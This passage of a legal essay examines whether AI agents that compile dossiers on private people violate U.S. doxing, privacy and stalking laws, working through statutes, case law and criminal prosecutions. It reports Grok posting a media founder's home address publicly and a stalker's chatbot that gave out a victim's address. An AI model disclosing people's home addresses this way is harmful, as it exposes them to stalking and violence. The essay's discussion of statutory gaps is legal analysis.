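The U.S. Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), when it relied on "practical obscurity" to let the FBI withhold rap sheets. Solove built on the case in *Access and Aggregation* (2002), an article about the "digital biography" that combined public records produce. He proposes that governments release public records with conditions that let people use them to watch over officials but not to profile private citizens.

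In a 2004 article, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum set out her theory of contextual integrity, which holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting. Those norms cover what is appropriate to reveal and who may receive it. Under this theory, moving information into a setting with different norms violates privacy, even if many people already knew it. The running club's members may therefore know the woman's route home, but an agent that passes it to her former partner violates the norms under which she shared it.

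The argument gained its most prominent judicial support in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Without a warrant, the police had obtained 127 days of location records, nearly 13,000 points, from a robbery suspect's mobile phone companies. The government argued that he had no privacy in information he had shared with the companies, and that he had made most of his journeys in public view. Five justices disagreed because the points together revealed his family, political, professional, religious and sexual associations, and because the technology had removed the practical limits that once made such close tracking rare. Both reasons apply equally to an AI agent that writes a 12,800-word dossier for $100.

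This is a persuasive account of the harm, but it is much weaker evidence that compiling a dossier is unlawful today. *Carpenter* rests on the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government and does not apply to a jealous acquaintance. The location records in that case were also confidential, unlike the woman's deed. The rap-sheet case interpreted a statute about what federal agencies must release. The same nine justices decided *Florida Star* three months later and protected a newspaper that had published a rape victim's name. Solove and Nissenbaum propose how the law should treat aggregation, but neither describes a rule that an American court would enforce against the landlord.

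Solove's idea of releasing records on conditions has the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, because the Supreme Court in *Florida Star* told governments to protect information at its source. A case about Pennsylvania's voter lists could show how far such conditions can go. The lists include home addresses, party affiliation and voting history, and the state gives them out but forbids recipients to post them online. In September 2026, EPIC urged a federal appeals court to uphold the ban, arguing that a limit on using and transferring the records doesn't restrict protected speech. *Sorrell* makes that argument harder, because the Supreme Court said there that restricting what people do with information they already have can burden their speech. Conditions bind the people who accept them, so if a recipient posts the list anyway, it is much less clear that a stranger whose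 agent later finds it has done anything wrong.

### When a machine compiles for one reader

The leading cases protected people who chose what to tell the public. An agent's dossier differs because software chose the words and perhaps only one person will read them. Software has no First Amendment rights, so any protection has to come from the rights of the people who run it or read its output.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects AI output because of the rights of developers and users. Developers make choices about what their systems produce, and users have a right to receive information and use it in their own speech. Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a developer cannot be communicating through a model's answer because it doesn't know what the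 model will write in response to a given request. A federal judge in Florida considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used a companion chatbot. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

For dossiers, the user's right to information may matter more. Most of the facts come from pages that people wrote and published, and the user could lawfully have read all of them himself. It would be odd if he lost that freedom by using a faster tool. Salib's objection applies more strongly to the agent's inferences and mistakes, which no human wrote or meant to convey.

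The First Amendment may protect a dossier less when it goes to a single reader. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had sent a false report about a Vermont building firm to five subscribers, who had agreed not to pass it on. *Sorrell* cites the case to show that a credit report is speech. But the main opinion in *Greenmoss* also said that the report deserved less protection than speech on public matters because it interested only the agency and a few customers. In 2001, a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to accurate information when it upheld a ban on selling marketing lists drawn from people's credit files. A law against handing over certain dossiers might therefore be easier to defend than a law against publishing them. It would also address one of the objections in *Florida Star*, that Florida had punished newspapers but not people who spread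 the same name privately.

*Greenmoss* also shows why truth matters to this protection. A 17-year-old student employed by the credit agency to read bankruptcy filings attributed a former Greenmoss employee's bankruptcy to Greenmoss itself. Greenmoss won damages for defamation, and the Supreme Court upheld them. Including a namesake's eviction in the woman's dossier is the same kind of error, and the *Daily Mail* test would not protect it.

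## When does a dossier fall under a doxing law?

American doxing laws target disclosure, so a dossier normally falls under one only when somebody passes it on. Statutes in California, Illinois, Oregon, Texas and Washington, and a narrower federal one, don't prohibit searching for facts about a person or combining them into a profile. If a woman's former partner has an agent compile a dossier on her and keeps it to himself, he has probably not violated any of these laws, even if he means her harm. If he posts it on a forum so that strangers will turn up at her door, he has done what the laws were meant to stop.

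When the agent answered the former partner, the company that runs it sent the woman's address to one person in private. Whether that is a disclosure depends on the statute.

### The five elements

A prosecutor or the dossier's subject may have to prove up to five things under a doxing law: the act, the kind of information, the lack of consent, the defendant's mental state and the result.

Texas requires only three of these elements. Under the text the Texas Legislature adopted in 2025, a person commits a crime by posting somebody's home address or telephone number on a public website, or disclosing it through an electronic communication, with intent to cause harm or a threat of harm to that individual or their household. The text does not mention consent. It also does not require actual harm, although a bodily injury makes the offence a more serious misdemeanour.

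Illinois's *Civil Liability for Doxing Act*, in force since January 2024, requires all five and lets the subject sue. Washington's *Unauthorized publication of personal identifying information* (2023) does the same. Oregon's civil claim is in *Action for improper disclosure of private information* (2021), a section of the Oregon Revised Statutes. The state added a crime with *Senate Bill 1121* (2025), which took effect in January 2026.

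California's *Penal Code section 653.2* makes doxing a misdemeanour with up to a year in jail. Section 1708.89 of the state's Civil Code (reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack) lets the subject sue over the same conduct for between $1,500 and $30,000, plus compensation for actual losses. The federal statute, *Protection of individuals performing certain official duties* (U.S. Code, 2018), protects only certain people and their immediate families. The people covered include jurors, witnesses and court officers, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the same name.

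| Law | Act | Information | Mental state | Result | Applies to facts already public? | Is recklessness enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, crime and civil claim | Electronically distributing, publishing, emailing, hyperlinking or offering for download | Personal identifying information, including images | Intent to cause fear for safety, and the purpose of imminent harassment, injury or unwanted contact by a third party | Crime: none, but the disclosure must be likely to produce that conduct. Civil claim: also harm, to recover damages | Yes, no exception | No |
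| Illinois, civil claim | Making available to another person, except in a private message to one person | Identifying details combined with linked facts | Intent that someone use it to harm or harass, plus knowledge or recklessness about likely death, injury or stalking | Significant distress or economic injury, fear of death or serious injury, or a disrupted life | Yes, no exception | No |
| Texas, crime | Posting on a public website or disclosing electronically | Home address or telephone number | Intent to cause harm or a threat of harm | None | Yes, no exception | No |
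| Washington, civil claim | Making available to another person by any means | Identifying details combined with linked facts | Intent, knowledge or recklessness about use for harm | Physical or significant economic injury, mental anguish, fear of death or serious injury, or a disrupted life | Yes, expressly | Yes |
| Oregon, civil claim | Knowingly causing a disclosure, which includes a transfer | Home address, personal contact details, employer's or relatives' contact details, children's photographs or school | Intent to stalk, harass or injure | Stalking, severe distress or injury, which a reasonable person would also suffer | Yes, but publicity can weaken the claim | No |
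| Oregon, crime | Same as the civil claim | Same as the civil claim | Intent to stalk, injure or damage property | Actual stalking, injury or damage | Yes, no exception | No |
| Federal, crime | Making publicly available | Home address, telephone number, personal email or Social Security number of a protected person | Intent to threaten, intimidate or incite violence, or intent and knowledge that someone will use it to threaten, intimidate or help commit violence | None | Probably, though a defendant could dispute it | No |

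### Is an answer to one user a disclosure?

Under the federal statute, it is not. The offender must make the information "publicly available", and a private chat doesn't do that.

Illinois reaches much the same result through its definition of publishing. Its Act covers making information available to another person, but excludes a private communication to one other person in which an individual can reasonably expect privacy. A chatbot's answer to a single user seems to fit the exclusion, although the legislators were probably thinking of two people exchanging messages. If the user then sends the dossier to a group chat, the exclusion no longer protects him.

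Texas has moved in the opposite direction. Its original law, from 2023, covered only public websites. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis H.B. 3425* explains that the 2025 amendment was meant to add emails, phone calls and instant messages, because people also dox others through electronic messages. *Unlawful Disclosure of Residence Address or Telephone Number*, a guide from the Texas law firm Saputo Law, quotes the resulting definition of an electronic communication as a transfer of writing, images or data "of any nature" by wire, radio or similar means. The definition sets no minimum number of recipients, so an agent's private answer containing the woman's address literally fits it, although the company would commit a crime only if it also intended harm.

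In Washington, Oregon, California and Texas, handing over a dossier can satisfy the act element without anyone publishing it. In Washington, it is enough to make the information available to "another person" in speech, in writing or electronically. Oregon counts a transfer as a disclosure. California's list of acts includes emailing, which often has a single recipient, and hyperlinking, so an answer that only links to the woman's entry on a people-search site could count too. No court appears to have decided whether handing over a dossier is enough when an AI agent does it.

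The user's position is simpler in most states, because receiving information is not disclosing it. Oregon might be an exception, because its statutes apply to a person who "knowingly caused" personal information to be disclosed and don't specify a recipient. A former partner who asks an agent for the woman's address has arguably caused the agent to transfer it to him. If he did so to stalk her, and then stalked her, he would also meet the other elements.

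A court would probably resist that reading. Looking someone up in an old telephone directory would then count as doxing whenever stalking followed, which is a strange use of the word "disclose". Supporters of the civil law also told legislators that its drafters had written it "very, very narrowly", according to the Oregon Court of Appeals in *DeHart v. Tofte* (2023). The wording fits better when the user tells an agent to post the dossier on a social media account, because he has then caused a disclosure, even though the software carried it out. The other statutes would probably apply to him too, since everyone who publishes online uses software.

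A user who forwards a dossier is the one disclosing it. If the landlord emails his dossier to a business partner, he has published it under Washington law. But the state exempts information sent to or within a company through a private channel, provided that the sender acts in good faith for a legitimate purpose and reasonably believes the information is accurate. The exemption fits ordinary tenant screening, but it would not protect a landlord who knew that the agent had confused the woman with someone of the same name.

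### What the dossier contains

The dossier must also include information that the statute protects. Texas protects only home addresses and telephone numbers. As Saputo Law points out, the crime does not cover photographs or information about somebody's family or work. A former partner who posted only the time and route of the woman's evening run would not commit this offence, even though those may be the most dangerous details in her dossier.

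The Illinois and Washington statutes come closest to recognising aggregation. They protect a name or other identifying detail "in combination with" other information linkable to the person, such as medical, financial, education and employment information. Almost everything in an agent's dossier could qualify. But a name and an address already meet the definition, and neither statute treats a longer profile as worse.

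Illinois law also requires that the published information itself identify the subject. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, reads this to mean that the information must identify the person without relying on outside sources. A dossier with the woman's name at the top meets this requirement, but a post that describes her house, job and dog without naming her may not, even though an agent could find her name within minutes.

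Mistakes can also create a gap. Suppose the former partner posts an outdated address for the woman in Texas to bring angry strangers to her door. The Texas statute covers someone who discloses an individual's address with intent to harm that individual or household. Read literally, it doesn't cover this post, because the address now belongs to a family he has never heard of, not to the woman he wants to harm. A prosecutor might still charge him with an attempt.

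None of the statutes has an exception for information that is already public. Washington's explicitly rules out the defences that the subject gave the information to the publisher voluntarily, that somebody had already disclosed it, or that anyone could find it through research. That provision may be hard to reconcile with *Publius*, where the judge objected to treating public and private addresses alike. Under the federal statute, a defendant might argue that he can't make an address "publicly available" if a people-search site already lists it.

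In Oregon, earlier publicity can defeat a claim in practice. *DeHart* began after three school board members voted to remove Black Lives Matter and Pride symbols from the district's schools. Parents in a private Facebook group of about 649 members responded by posting contact details or a website for the board members' employers. The board members sued under the doxing law. They said they had trouble sleeping and were afraid in public, and one believed he had lost his job because of the posts.

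The appeals court ruled for the parents. All three plaintiffs had publicised their workplaces on LinkedIn, on a campaign website or in a newspaper interview, and the court held that reasonable officials in their position would not suffer "severe emotional distress" from the parents' posts. It noted that posting an official's home address or the names of his children's schools would be more likely to cause such distress. The woman is not an official and never publicised her address, so *DeHart* would not help her former partner much.

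### Purpose, intent and recklessness

California's law requires the most unusual mental state. The defendant must intend to make the subject fear for her safety or her family's, and must disclose the information for the purpose of imminently causing unwanted physical contact, injury or harassment "by a third party". The former partner fits that description if he emails the dossier to five friends and asks them to hammer on the woman's door that night, but not if he emails it to one friend to ask which window is her bedroom because he plans to go there alone. In the second case the harassment would come from him, so prosecutors would have to use a stalking law or another offence.

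When the possible defendant is the company that runs the agent, the former partner becomes the third party, which removes one obstacle to a case against the company. A much larger obstacle remains, because the company must also have acted for the purpose of getting him to harass the person in the dossier. A firm that sells a general search agent has no such purpose, even if it has been careless. Whether the agent could have a purpose of its own is a separate dispute.

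Recklessness alone is enough only in Washington, where a publisher is liable for disregarding the risk that others will use the information to cause bodily injury or death, or to harass or stalk someone. The Illinois Act requires both knowledge of the danger or recklessness about it, and an intent that someone use the information to harm or harass the subject.

The Seventh Circuit interpreted the Illinois Act for the first time in May 2026, in *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms Inc*. A woman who had briefly dated Nikko D'Ambrosio described the experience in a Facebook group where about 100,000 members discuss men in the Chicago area. She included an abusive text message from him, and she and others posted his photograph. He sued her, the group's operators and others, arguing among other things that the woman and the operators had recklessly exposed him to violence or stalking by telling so many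 strangers about him.

The judges disagreed and upheld the dismissal of his case. The woman's posts did not call on anyone to act against him, and he identified no earlier attack on a man the group had discussed. The group existed to help women avoid such men, and its administrators warned members about the risks of confronting them. A large audience therefore doesn't prove recklessness by itself. The forum member who posts a dossier beneath other members' threats would find it much harder to contest recklessness.

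An AI agent's chat log could provide similar evidence. If a user writes that he wants to frighten the woman and then asks for her address, anyone who reads the exchange can see the risk. But usually nobody at the company reads it before the agent answers, so nobody there is aware of the risk.

### Consent and harm

Consent will rarely be in dispute, because few people would agree to let a stranger compile and circulate a dossier on them. The California and Illinois laws apply only if the subject did not consent, and Washington requires *express* consent for a publisher to escape liability. In Oregon, the plaintiff must also show that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that she had not consented. The parents in *DeHart* argued that they couldn't have known the officials would object to the posting of details they had publicised themselves, but the court did not need to decide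 that point.

The resulting harm matters more. In Illinois and Washington, the woman could point to significant economic injury or a "substantial life disruption". Both statutes give moving house and changing her route to work as examples of such disruption. Distress must be more than "trivial or transitory" in both states. Oregon's new crime is harder to establish because somebody must stalk or injure the subject or damage her property. Posting her address to frighten her would not be enough, even if she was frightened.

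If a law requires a result, a dossier can circulate for months before its subject has a claim. Texas law and the federal statute don't require one, so a prosecutor could act as soon as the former partner discloses the address with the required intent, before anyone goes to the woman's home.

### Grok's public reply and a private answer

In late 2025, Grok posted the home address of a media company's founder in a public reply on the social network X. Suppose the founder could sue under either the Washington or the Illinois law.

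In Washington, the reply would clearly count as publication, and xAI, Grok's developer, could not defend itself by showing that the address was available elsewhere. xAI presumably didn't want anybody to hurt the founder, so he would need evidence of recklessness, for instance that people at the company knew Grok gave out home addresses on request, recognised that strangers might use them to harass the residents, and did nothing. Futurism's test of Grok would be useful evidence in a case about a later reply, since the company could have read the results. The founder would also have to show that the reply affected him, for instance by causing protracted anguish or a change in his daily routine.

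He would have more trouble in Illinois. The Act applies to an "individual" who publishes the information, a term that doesn't cover software or, in ordinary usage, a company. An entity is liable only if it directs others to dox somebody and knowingly benefits from a venture that it knew involved doxing. Answering questions with a chatbot falls far short of that. The person who prompted the reply is an individual, but the address appeared under Grok's name. If that user had asked in public so that a hostile crowd would see the answer, a court might decide that the user had published the address through Grok. A user who was merely curious lacked the required intent in any case.

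Suppose Grok had given the same answer in a private chat. Washington's act element would still be met, because the user is "another person". Recklessness would then depend on the risk from one user instead of everybody on X. That might help xAI if the user had asked an innocuous question, or hurt it if its staff had seen a message in which the user described a plan to attack the founder. In Illinois, the exclusion for private communications would probably end the case before anyone considered xAI's mental state.

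Because the answer is private, what the user does next also matters. He has published nothing under either state's law if he keeps the address to himself. If he posts it and suggests that people visit the founder, he is an individual who has published it to many people, and the suggestion is evidence of his intent. xAI could also raise a defence under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from some claims over other people's content, because Illinois and Washington both preserve it.

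### How often are these laws used?

There seems to be no national count of doxing cases, but they appear to be rare. California criminalized doxing more than a decade before legislators proposed the civil claim. According to the Daily Journal's *California to legislate cause of action for doxing victims* (2024), the claim was meant to address the lack of criminal prosecutions. One reason may be the requirement of imminent harassment by a third party, which means that prosecutors must prove what the defendant wanted someone else to do and how soon.

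The civil laws have not produced many leading decisions either. The Seventh Circuit first ruled on the Illinois Act more than two years after it took effect, and the plaintiff lost. In July 2026 an architect whose firm works for federal immigration authorities dropped a suit against a site that targets such contractors. Nanguneri (2026) called the suit "novel" in *Oregon architect whose firm helps feds drops doxing lawsuit against anti-ICE website*. Published rulings understate the number of cases, because guilty pleas and settlements seldom produce a ruling. Still, there was little sign of the surge in cases that worried the only California Assembly member to vote against the civil bill. According to CalMatters' *Give doxxing victims the right to sue*, she generally opposes new rights to sue because they clog up the courts.

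### Reporting and the naming of officials

Doxing laws can discourage people from speaking even if lawsuits under them rarely succeed. Eric Goldman, a law professor, welcomed the outcome of the Illinois case but remains "extremely nervous" about doxing statutes. In *Court Rejects Lawsuit Over Online Criticisms of a Dater* (2026), he argues that a recklessness standard lets plaintiffs turn ordinary online talk into disputes, and that people, including government officials, often mislabel things as doxing. He expects the statutes to encourage SLAPPs, lawsuits that aim to silence critics by making them pay to defend themselves.

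Naming people to pressure them is also an old political tactic. Volokh and Bambauer's *Free Speech and Doxing* discusses civil rights boycotts alongside the online outrage at the dentist who shot Cecil the lion. A broad doxing law could cover both. Hudson, a law professor writing for the free speech group FIRE, adds that the law on threats, incitement, harassment and the disclosure of private facts already covers much of the harm.

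Hudson's point is weakest in the case best suited to a doxing law. Somebody who posts the woman's accurate address once, without a threat, has not necessarily engaged in a course of conduct, and the tort of disclosing private facts is little use if the address is in a public record. If he posted it so that others would attack her, a doxing law may be the only law that applies.

Supporters reply that intent requirements and exemptions protect legitimate speech. The history of Oregon's civil law supports this argument. The original bill would have let people sue over disclosures made with intent to "humiliate" them. A representative of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, warned that this could cover people who expose extremists or report stories of public interest. Legislators replaced "humiliate" with "stalk" and defined the other harms more narrowly.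 Illinois and Washington exempt constitutionally protected speech and have provisions for the press. Illinois also lets courts award legal fees to defendants who have faced frivolous claims.

These safeguards should protect the reporter who publishes a councillor's address to show that she lives outside her district, because he does not intend to harm her. But it could take him a long time to win in court. The parents in *DeHart* posted in August 2021, lost in the trial court and won on appeal in July 2023, even though Oregon has a special procedure for ending such cases early. In Washington the reporter would depend more on the exemptions, because a plaintiff could allege recklessness without claiming that he meant harm.

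Texas gives a reporter even less protection. Its general doxing law exempts public servants who disclose information as part of their duties, but not journalists, so he would have to rely on his lack of intent. A related Texas offence covers disclosing a public servant's address to cause harm in retaliation for her public service. If she demands in writing, for safety reasons, that he remove her address from a website and he doesn't do so within 48 hours, his failure is prima facie evidence of intent to cause harm, which can establish intent unless he rebuts it. This would apply even if he left an accurate story online because he thought the public should see it.

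Legislators have nevertheless continued to add protections for officials. California Civil Code *§ 1798.84.1* (2025) prohibits people and businesses from selling or trading officials' home addresses online with intent to cause imminent harm. Laws without such an intent requirement are more exposed to a constitutional challenge. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down West Virginia's version of Daniel's Law, which relied on what a reasonable person would believe, The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *Court Strikes Down W.Va. "Doxing" Law Banning Publishing Home Addresses* (2025).

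## When does compiling a dossier count as stalking or harassment?

Most doxing laws don't apply to the former partner while he keeps his dossier on the woman to himself. Stalking laws might, because they cover what he does to her over time, whether or not he publishes anything. But compiling a single dossier is rarely enough. Under federal law, he must mean to harm, harass or intimidate her, act at least twice, and either frighten her or do something likely to distress her. An agent that reports on her every morning makes it easier to show repeated acts, but fear and distress are hard to prove as long as she doesn't know about the reports.

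### The federal statute

The federal stalking offence is in 18 U.S.C. § 2261A. Its first paragraph mainly covers offenders who travel, for instance across a state line. The second, § 2261A(2), covers those who use the mail, the internet or similar facilities, and someone using an AI agent is more likely to violate this paragraph than the first.

The wording on intent mentions placing a person "under surveillance", which seems to fit a monitoring agent well, but it covers only surveillance meant to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone. A man who has an agent follow his former partner's posts because he misses her, or wonders whether she has met anybody, does not have that purpose, even if she would be horrified to find out.

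The section doesn't define surveillance, so it is uncertain whether reading someone's public posts qualifies. In *People v. Sullivan* (2002), a Colorado appeals court interpreted similar words in that state's stalking law broadly. It held that a husband who hid a GPS device in his wife's car had placed her under surveillance, even though he tracked her through the device instead of watching her himself. An agent that works out where the woman has been from race results and tagged photographs does something similar, only less precisely. Prosecutors could often avoid the issue, because intent to harass her meets the intent requirement on its own.

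The section doesn't define "harass" either. In *United States v. Yung* (2022), the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania read the word narrowly so that the law would not punish protected speech. The defendant had waged an online campaign against an alumni interviewer after a law school rejected him. The court held that a person intends to harass only if he means to distress the victim by threatening, intimidating or doing something similar. On that reading, a user who only wants to annoy the woman isn't stalking her under this law.

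Prosecutors can easily meet the internet requirement, since even a model that runs on a home computer has to go online to search. An earlier version of *18 USC 2261A* generally protected only people in a different state or tribal jurisdiction from the defendant, but the current text can apply even if the man and the woman live in the same state.

The statute's fear of death or serious injury can be for the woman herself, a close relative, her partner or her pet. The alternative, substantial emotional distress, doesn't require a fear of injury.

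Federal stalking does not require violence, which mattered in the case of Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with stalking and killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. The charge carrying a possible death sentence required a crime of violence, and the judge ruled in Garnett's *Opinion & Order* (2026) that federal stalking is not one. She imagined several cases in which someone could be guilty of stalking resulting in death without committing a violent act, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Why the Death Penalty Is Off the Table for Luigi Mangione*. Mangione pleaded guilty to the federal stalking charges in August and is due to be sentenced on December 18, according to AP's *A timeline of Luigi Mangione’s criminal cases* (2026).

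### When searches become a course of conduct

Under the federal definition that FindLaw reproduces, a course of conduct requires two or more acts "evidencing a continuity of purpose". An agent may run hundreds of searches to compile one dossier, and a prosecutor could try to count each search as a separate act. But the searches all follow from one request and lead to one answer, so a court would more likely see a single act, as it would if the user had hired an investigator for one job.

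Scheduled monitoring raises the opposite problem, because one instruction can produce a report every day for months. The man's lawyer could argue that he acted only once, when he typed the instruction, and that the software produced the reports without him. That argument would be fairly weak if he opened the reports each morning, asked follow-up questions and left the agent running, but much stronger if he read the first report and forgot about the others. The operator's logs could show which of these happened.

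Stalking need not be spread over weeks. In 2025, according to prosecutors, Cynthia Raygoza and others followed an immigration officer from a federal building to his home in California, shouted at him in front of his wife and children, and told the neighbours his job. They also livestreamed the scene, along with his street name and house number, and other people then joined them. A jury found Raygoza guilty of stalking in February 2026. Her lawyers asked the judge to set aside the verdict, arguing in their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that the government had turned a ninety-minute protest into a stalking offence. The two sides had also disagreed about how to explain the elements of stalking to the jury, according to the government's *Index of Disputed Proposed Jury Instructions* (2026).

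Even if ninety minutes is long enough, the case doesn't help much with an agent that works for ninety minutes, because each thing the officer saw and heard the protesters do was a separate human act. The comparison is closer when a dossier leads to contact. If the former partner requests the woman's new address on Monday and waits outside it on Friday, those are two acts, and the visit helps show why he made the request.

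### A dossier that its subject never discovers

People can't be frightened or distressed by a dossier they don't know about. This would have been a serious obstacle to prosecution under the 2009 text of the federal stalking law, as reproduced by TRAC, a research organisation that collects federal enforcement data. The law's paragraph on internet use then applied to conduct that "causes" substantial emotional distress or puts the victim in reasonable fear. The text in the U.S. Code (2013) also covers conduct that attempts to cause such distress or "would be reasonably expected to cause" it.

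The attempt wording covers a man who sends the woman her own dossier to frighten her, even if she never reads it. The wording on expected distress is harder to apply to a man who keeps the dossier secret. It could refer to the likely effect of what he actually did. If he hid the file well and meant to keep it hidden, there was no reason to expect that it would upset her. The wording could also refer to how a reasonable woman would feel if she knew that her former partner received a daily report on her, and she would obviously be distressed.

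The first reading seems closer to the text, which refers to the distress the conduct would cause rather than the distress that full knowledge of it would cause. The practical argument for the second is that stalkers often watch in secret, and it would be strange if the most careful ones had the best defence. A court might compromise by asking whether she was likely to find out. For example, a man who boasts about his reports to mutual friends can expect her to hear about them.

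She may also find out from the police. Her distress would be real, and prosecutors could argue that his conduct caused it. He would reply that the police caused it by telling her. That argument sounds unattractive, but it has some force if he never contacted her and took care to avoid her notice.

To fear death or serious injury, the target must know of some danger, but she doesn't need to know about the research. For example, a woman who opens her door to an armed man is afraid even if she doesn't know how he found the house.

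### California and Illinois

State laws matter more to most victims, and they differ on intent. Section 646.9 of California's Penal Code applies only if the offender repeatedly follows or harasses the victim and makes a credible threat intended to put her in reasonable fear for her safety or her immediate family's. A pattern of conduct can imply the threat. But a man who only reads an agent's reports threatens nobody, and harassment under the section must actually alarm, annoy, torment or terrorise the victim. California's stalking law therefore doesn't cover him until he does something she notices.

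Under Illinois stalking law, it is enough that the offender "knows or should know" that his course of conduct would make a reasonable person fear for her safety or suffer emotional distress. He could be guilty even if he sincerely believed that the victim wouldn't mind. UK harassment law has a similar test. The Illinois statute lists monitoring, observing and surveilling among the acts that can make up a course of conduct, and it covers acts done indirectly or through a device. It doesn't require the victim to have felt fear. Of the laws discussed here, it comes closest to covering a man who has an agent watch his former partner and never contacts her.

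This lower standard can also cover people who mean no harm. Suppose the reporter has an agent check a councillor's posts and whereabouts every day for two months to find out whether she lives in her district. Under federal or California law, his lack of hostile intent protects him. In Illinois, the councillor could argue that such monitoring would frighten any reasonable person. The reporter would then have to rely on the statute's exemption for the lawful exercise of free speech and persuade a court that his newsgathering qualifies.

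In *People v. Relerford* (2017), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down part of the statute for a related reason. It held that the state could not make it a crime to communicate "to or about" someone merely because the speaker should have known that the words would cause distress. The court left the provisions on following and monitoring in place.

Harassment offences, which are often less serious than stalking, are usually no better suited to silent monitoring. Many require the offender to contact the victim or at least communicate something.

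### What *Counterman* changes

Under *Counterman v. Colorado*, a prosecution based on threats requires proof that the defendant was at least reckless. The defendant in that case had repeatedly messaged a singer, who stopped going out alone and cancelled performances. Because her fear alone could not support the conviction, the Supreme Court vacated the judgment and sent the case back (LegiSource, *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights*, 2024).

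*Counterman* becomes relevant when the man writes to the woman, but has no direct bearing while he only collects information about her. Suppose he sends her a photograph of her new front door with the words "nice colour". Neither is a threat on its face, but coming from a man she moved to get away from, they could easily frighten her. If the state prosecutes the message as a threat, it must prove that he was aware of that risk and disregarded it. The month of reports in his account would be useful evidence, because they show that he knew she had moved and that he took trouble to find her.

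The state might rely on the repeated contact instead of any threat. Some critics say the Supreme Court should have treated *Counterman* that way, since the charge was stalking. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the outcome, wrote separately that punishing a pattern of unwanted contact with one person raises fewer free speech concerns than punishing a single statement. Maine's highest court followed this approach in *State v. Labbe* (2024), holding that *Counterman* did not apply to a stalking charge based on repeated unwanted contact. First Amendment Watch quotes a commentator, Kurland, who likewise thinks *Counterman* affects stalking cases only where the conduct consists of communications.

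Other messages distress someone without threatening her or forming part of a campaign of contact, such as a series of posts about her on the defendant's own page. *Counterman* doesn't specify what mental state a prosecutor must prove for these, and after *Relerford* an Illinois prosecutor could not rely on what the defendant should have known. The issue arises less often under the federal statute, which always requires the prosecutor to prove an intent to harass or something worse.

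### Prosecutions so far

States prosecute most stalking, and federal prosecutions are uncommon. TRAC counted 40 federal stalking prosecutions and 34 convictions in fiscal year 2026 up to March. In the known federal cases, online research appears as preparation for much more serious conduct.

Vance Boelter's research resembled an agent's work more closely than most, although he did it by hand. In June 2025 he shot two Minnesota legislators and their spouses at home, killing Melissa Hortman and her husband. MN Crime's *Fed charges Boelter went to 4 homes in targeted shooting spree* reports that he had used people-search sites to compile a handwritten list of names and home addresses. 404 Media's *The People Search Sites in the Suspected Minnesota Killer's Notebook* adds that his notebooks named more than 45 state and federal officials and listed Hortman's address next to her name. The *Criminal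 Complaint* (2025) charged him with stalking by using a GPS system and the internet, among other things, "to plan and carry out" the attacks.

Boelter pleaded guilty to two counts of stalking and four other charges (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder*). He received consecutive life sentences plus 40 years (Ax, 2026, *Minnesota man gets life in prison for assassinating Democratic lawmaker*). The stalking counts concerned the two legislators he attacked, not the dozens of other people in his notebooks. Prosecutors had little need for more counts, so this doesn't prove that the lists would have been insufficient to support a charge. But nobody has tested a stalking charge on behalf of the people he only listed.

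Several recent stalking cases have involved AI, but not for compiling dossiers. James Florence of Massachusetts harassed more than a dozen women over 16 years. Among other things, he programmed chatbots to impersonate victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty* and later court papers. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* quotes the allegation that one chatbot could give users a woman's real address and then invite them over. Florence already had the women's details, and the chatbot gave them to strangers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admitted seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women*.

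Brett Dadig, a podcaster from the Pittsburgh area, relied on a chatbot's advice when he tried to meet women at gyms, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, alleged in *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025). He then turned up at women's homes and workplaces, threatened them and posted their names and locations. There were 11 victims in five states. CBS News' *Self-proclaimed Pittsburgh influencer indicted for stalking and harassing 11 women* identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT. Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts and was sentenced in October 2026 to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

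A Florida case shows how a chat log can suggest intent. After a breakup in March 2026, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT about his former girlfriend's interests and the places she often went. His messages soon turned to plans to rape and kill her, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Citing USA Today, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 says in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) that investigators received two months of his messages without ChatGPT's replies. One officer thought the messages showed repeated rehearsal and planning, not just venting.

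The man had also pestered the woman directly, using phone numbers generated with apps. He pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other felonies, which carried up to 25 years in prison. Under the plea agreement, he received eight years' probation and no felony conviction on his record. Prosecutors would have had a harder time bringing the case on the chats alone, because his calls and messages to her established the course of conduct.

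James Strahler received a much longer sentence, 15 years, for crimes that included threats and real and AI-generated sexual images of numerous victims (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Like the other three men, he did far more than have an AI system look somebody up. These cases show that using AI doesn't protect a stalker from prosecution, but they offer little guidance on whether a user who only compiles a dossier could be prosecuted.

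### Thirty days of reports and one message

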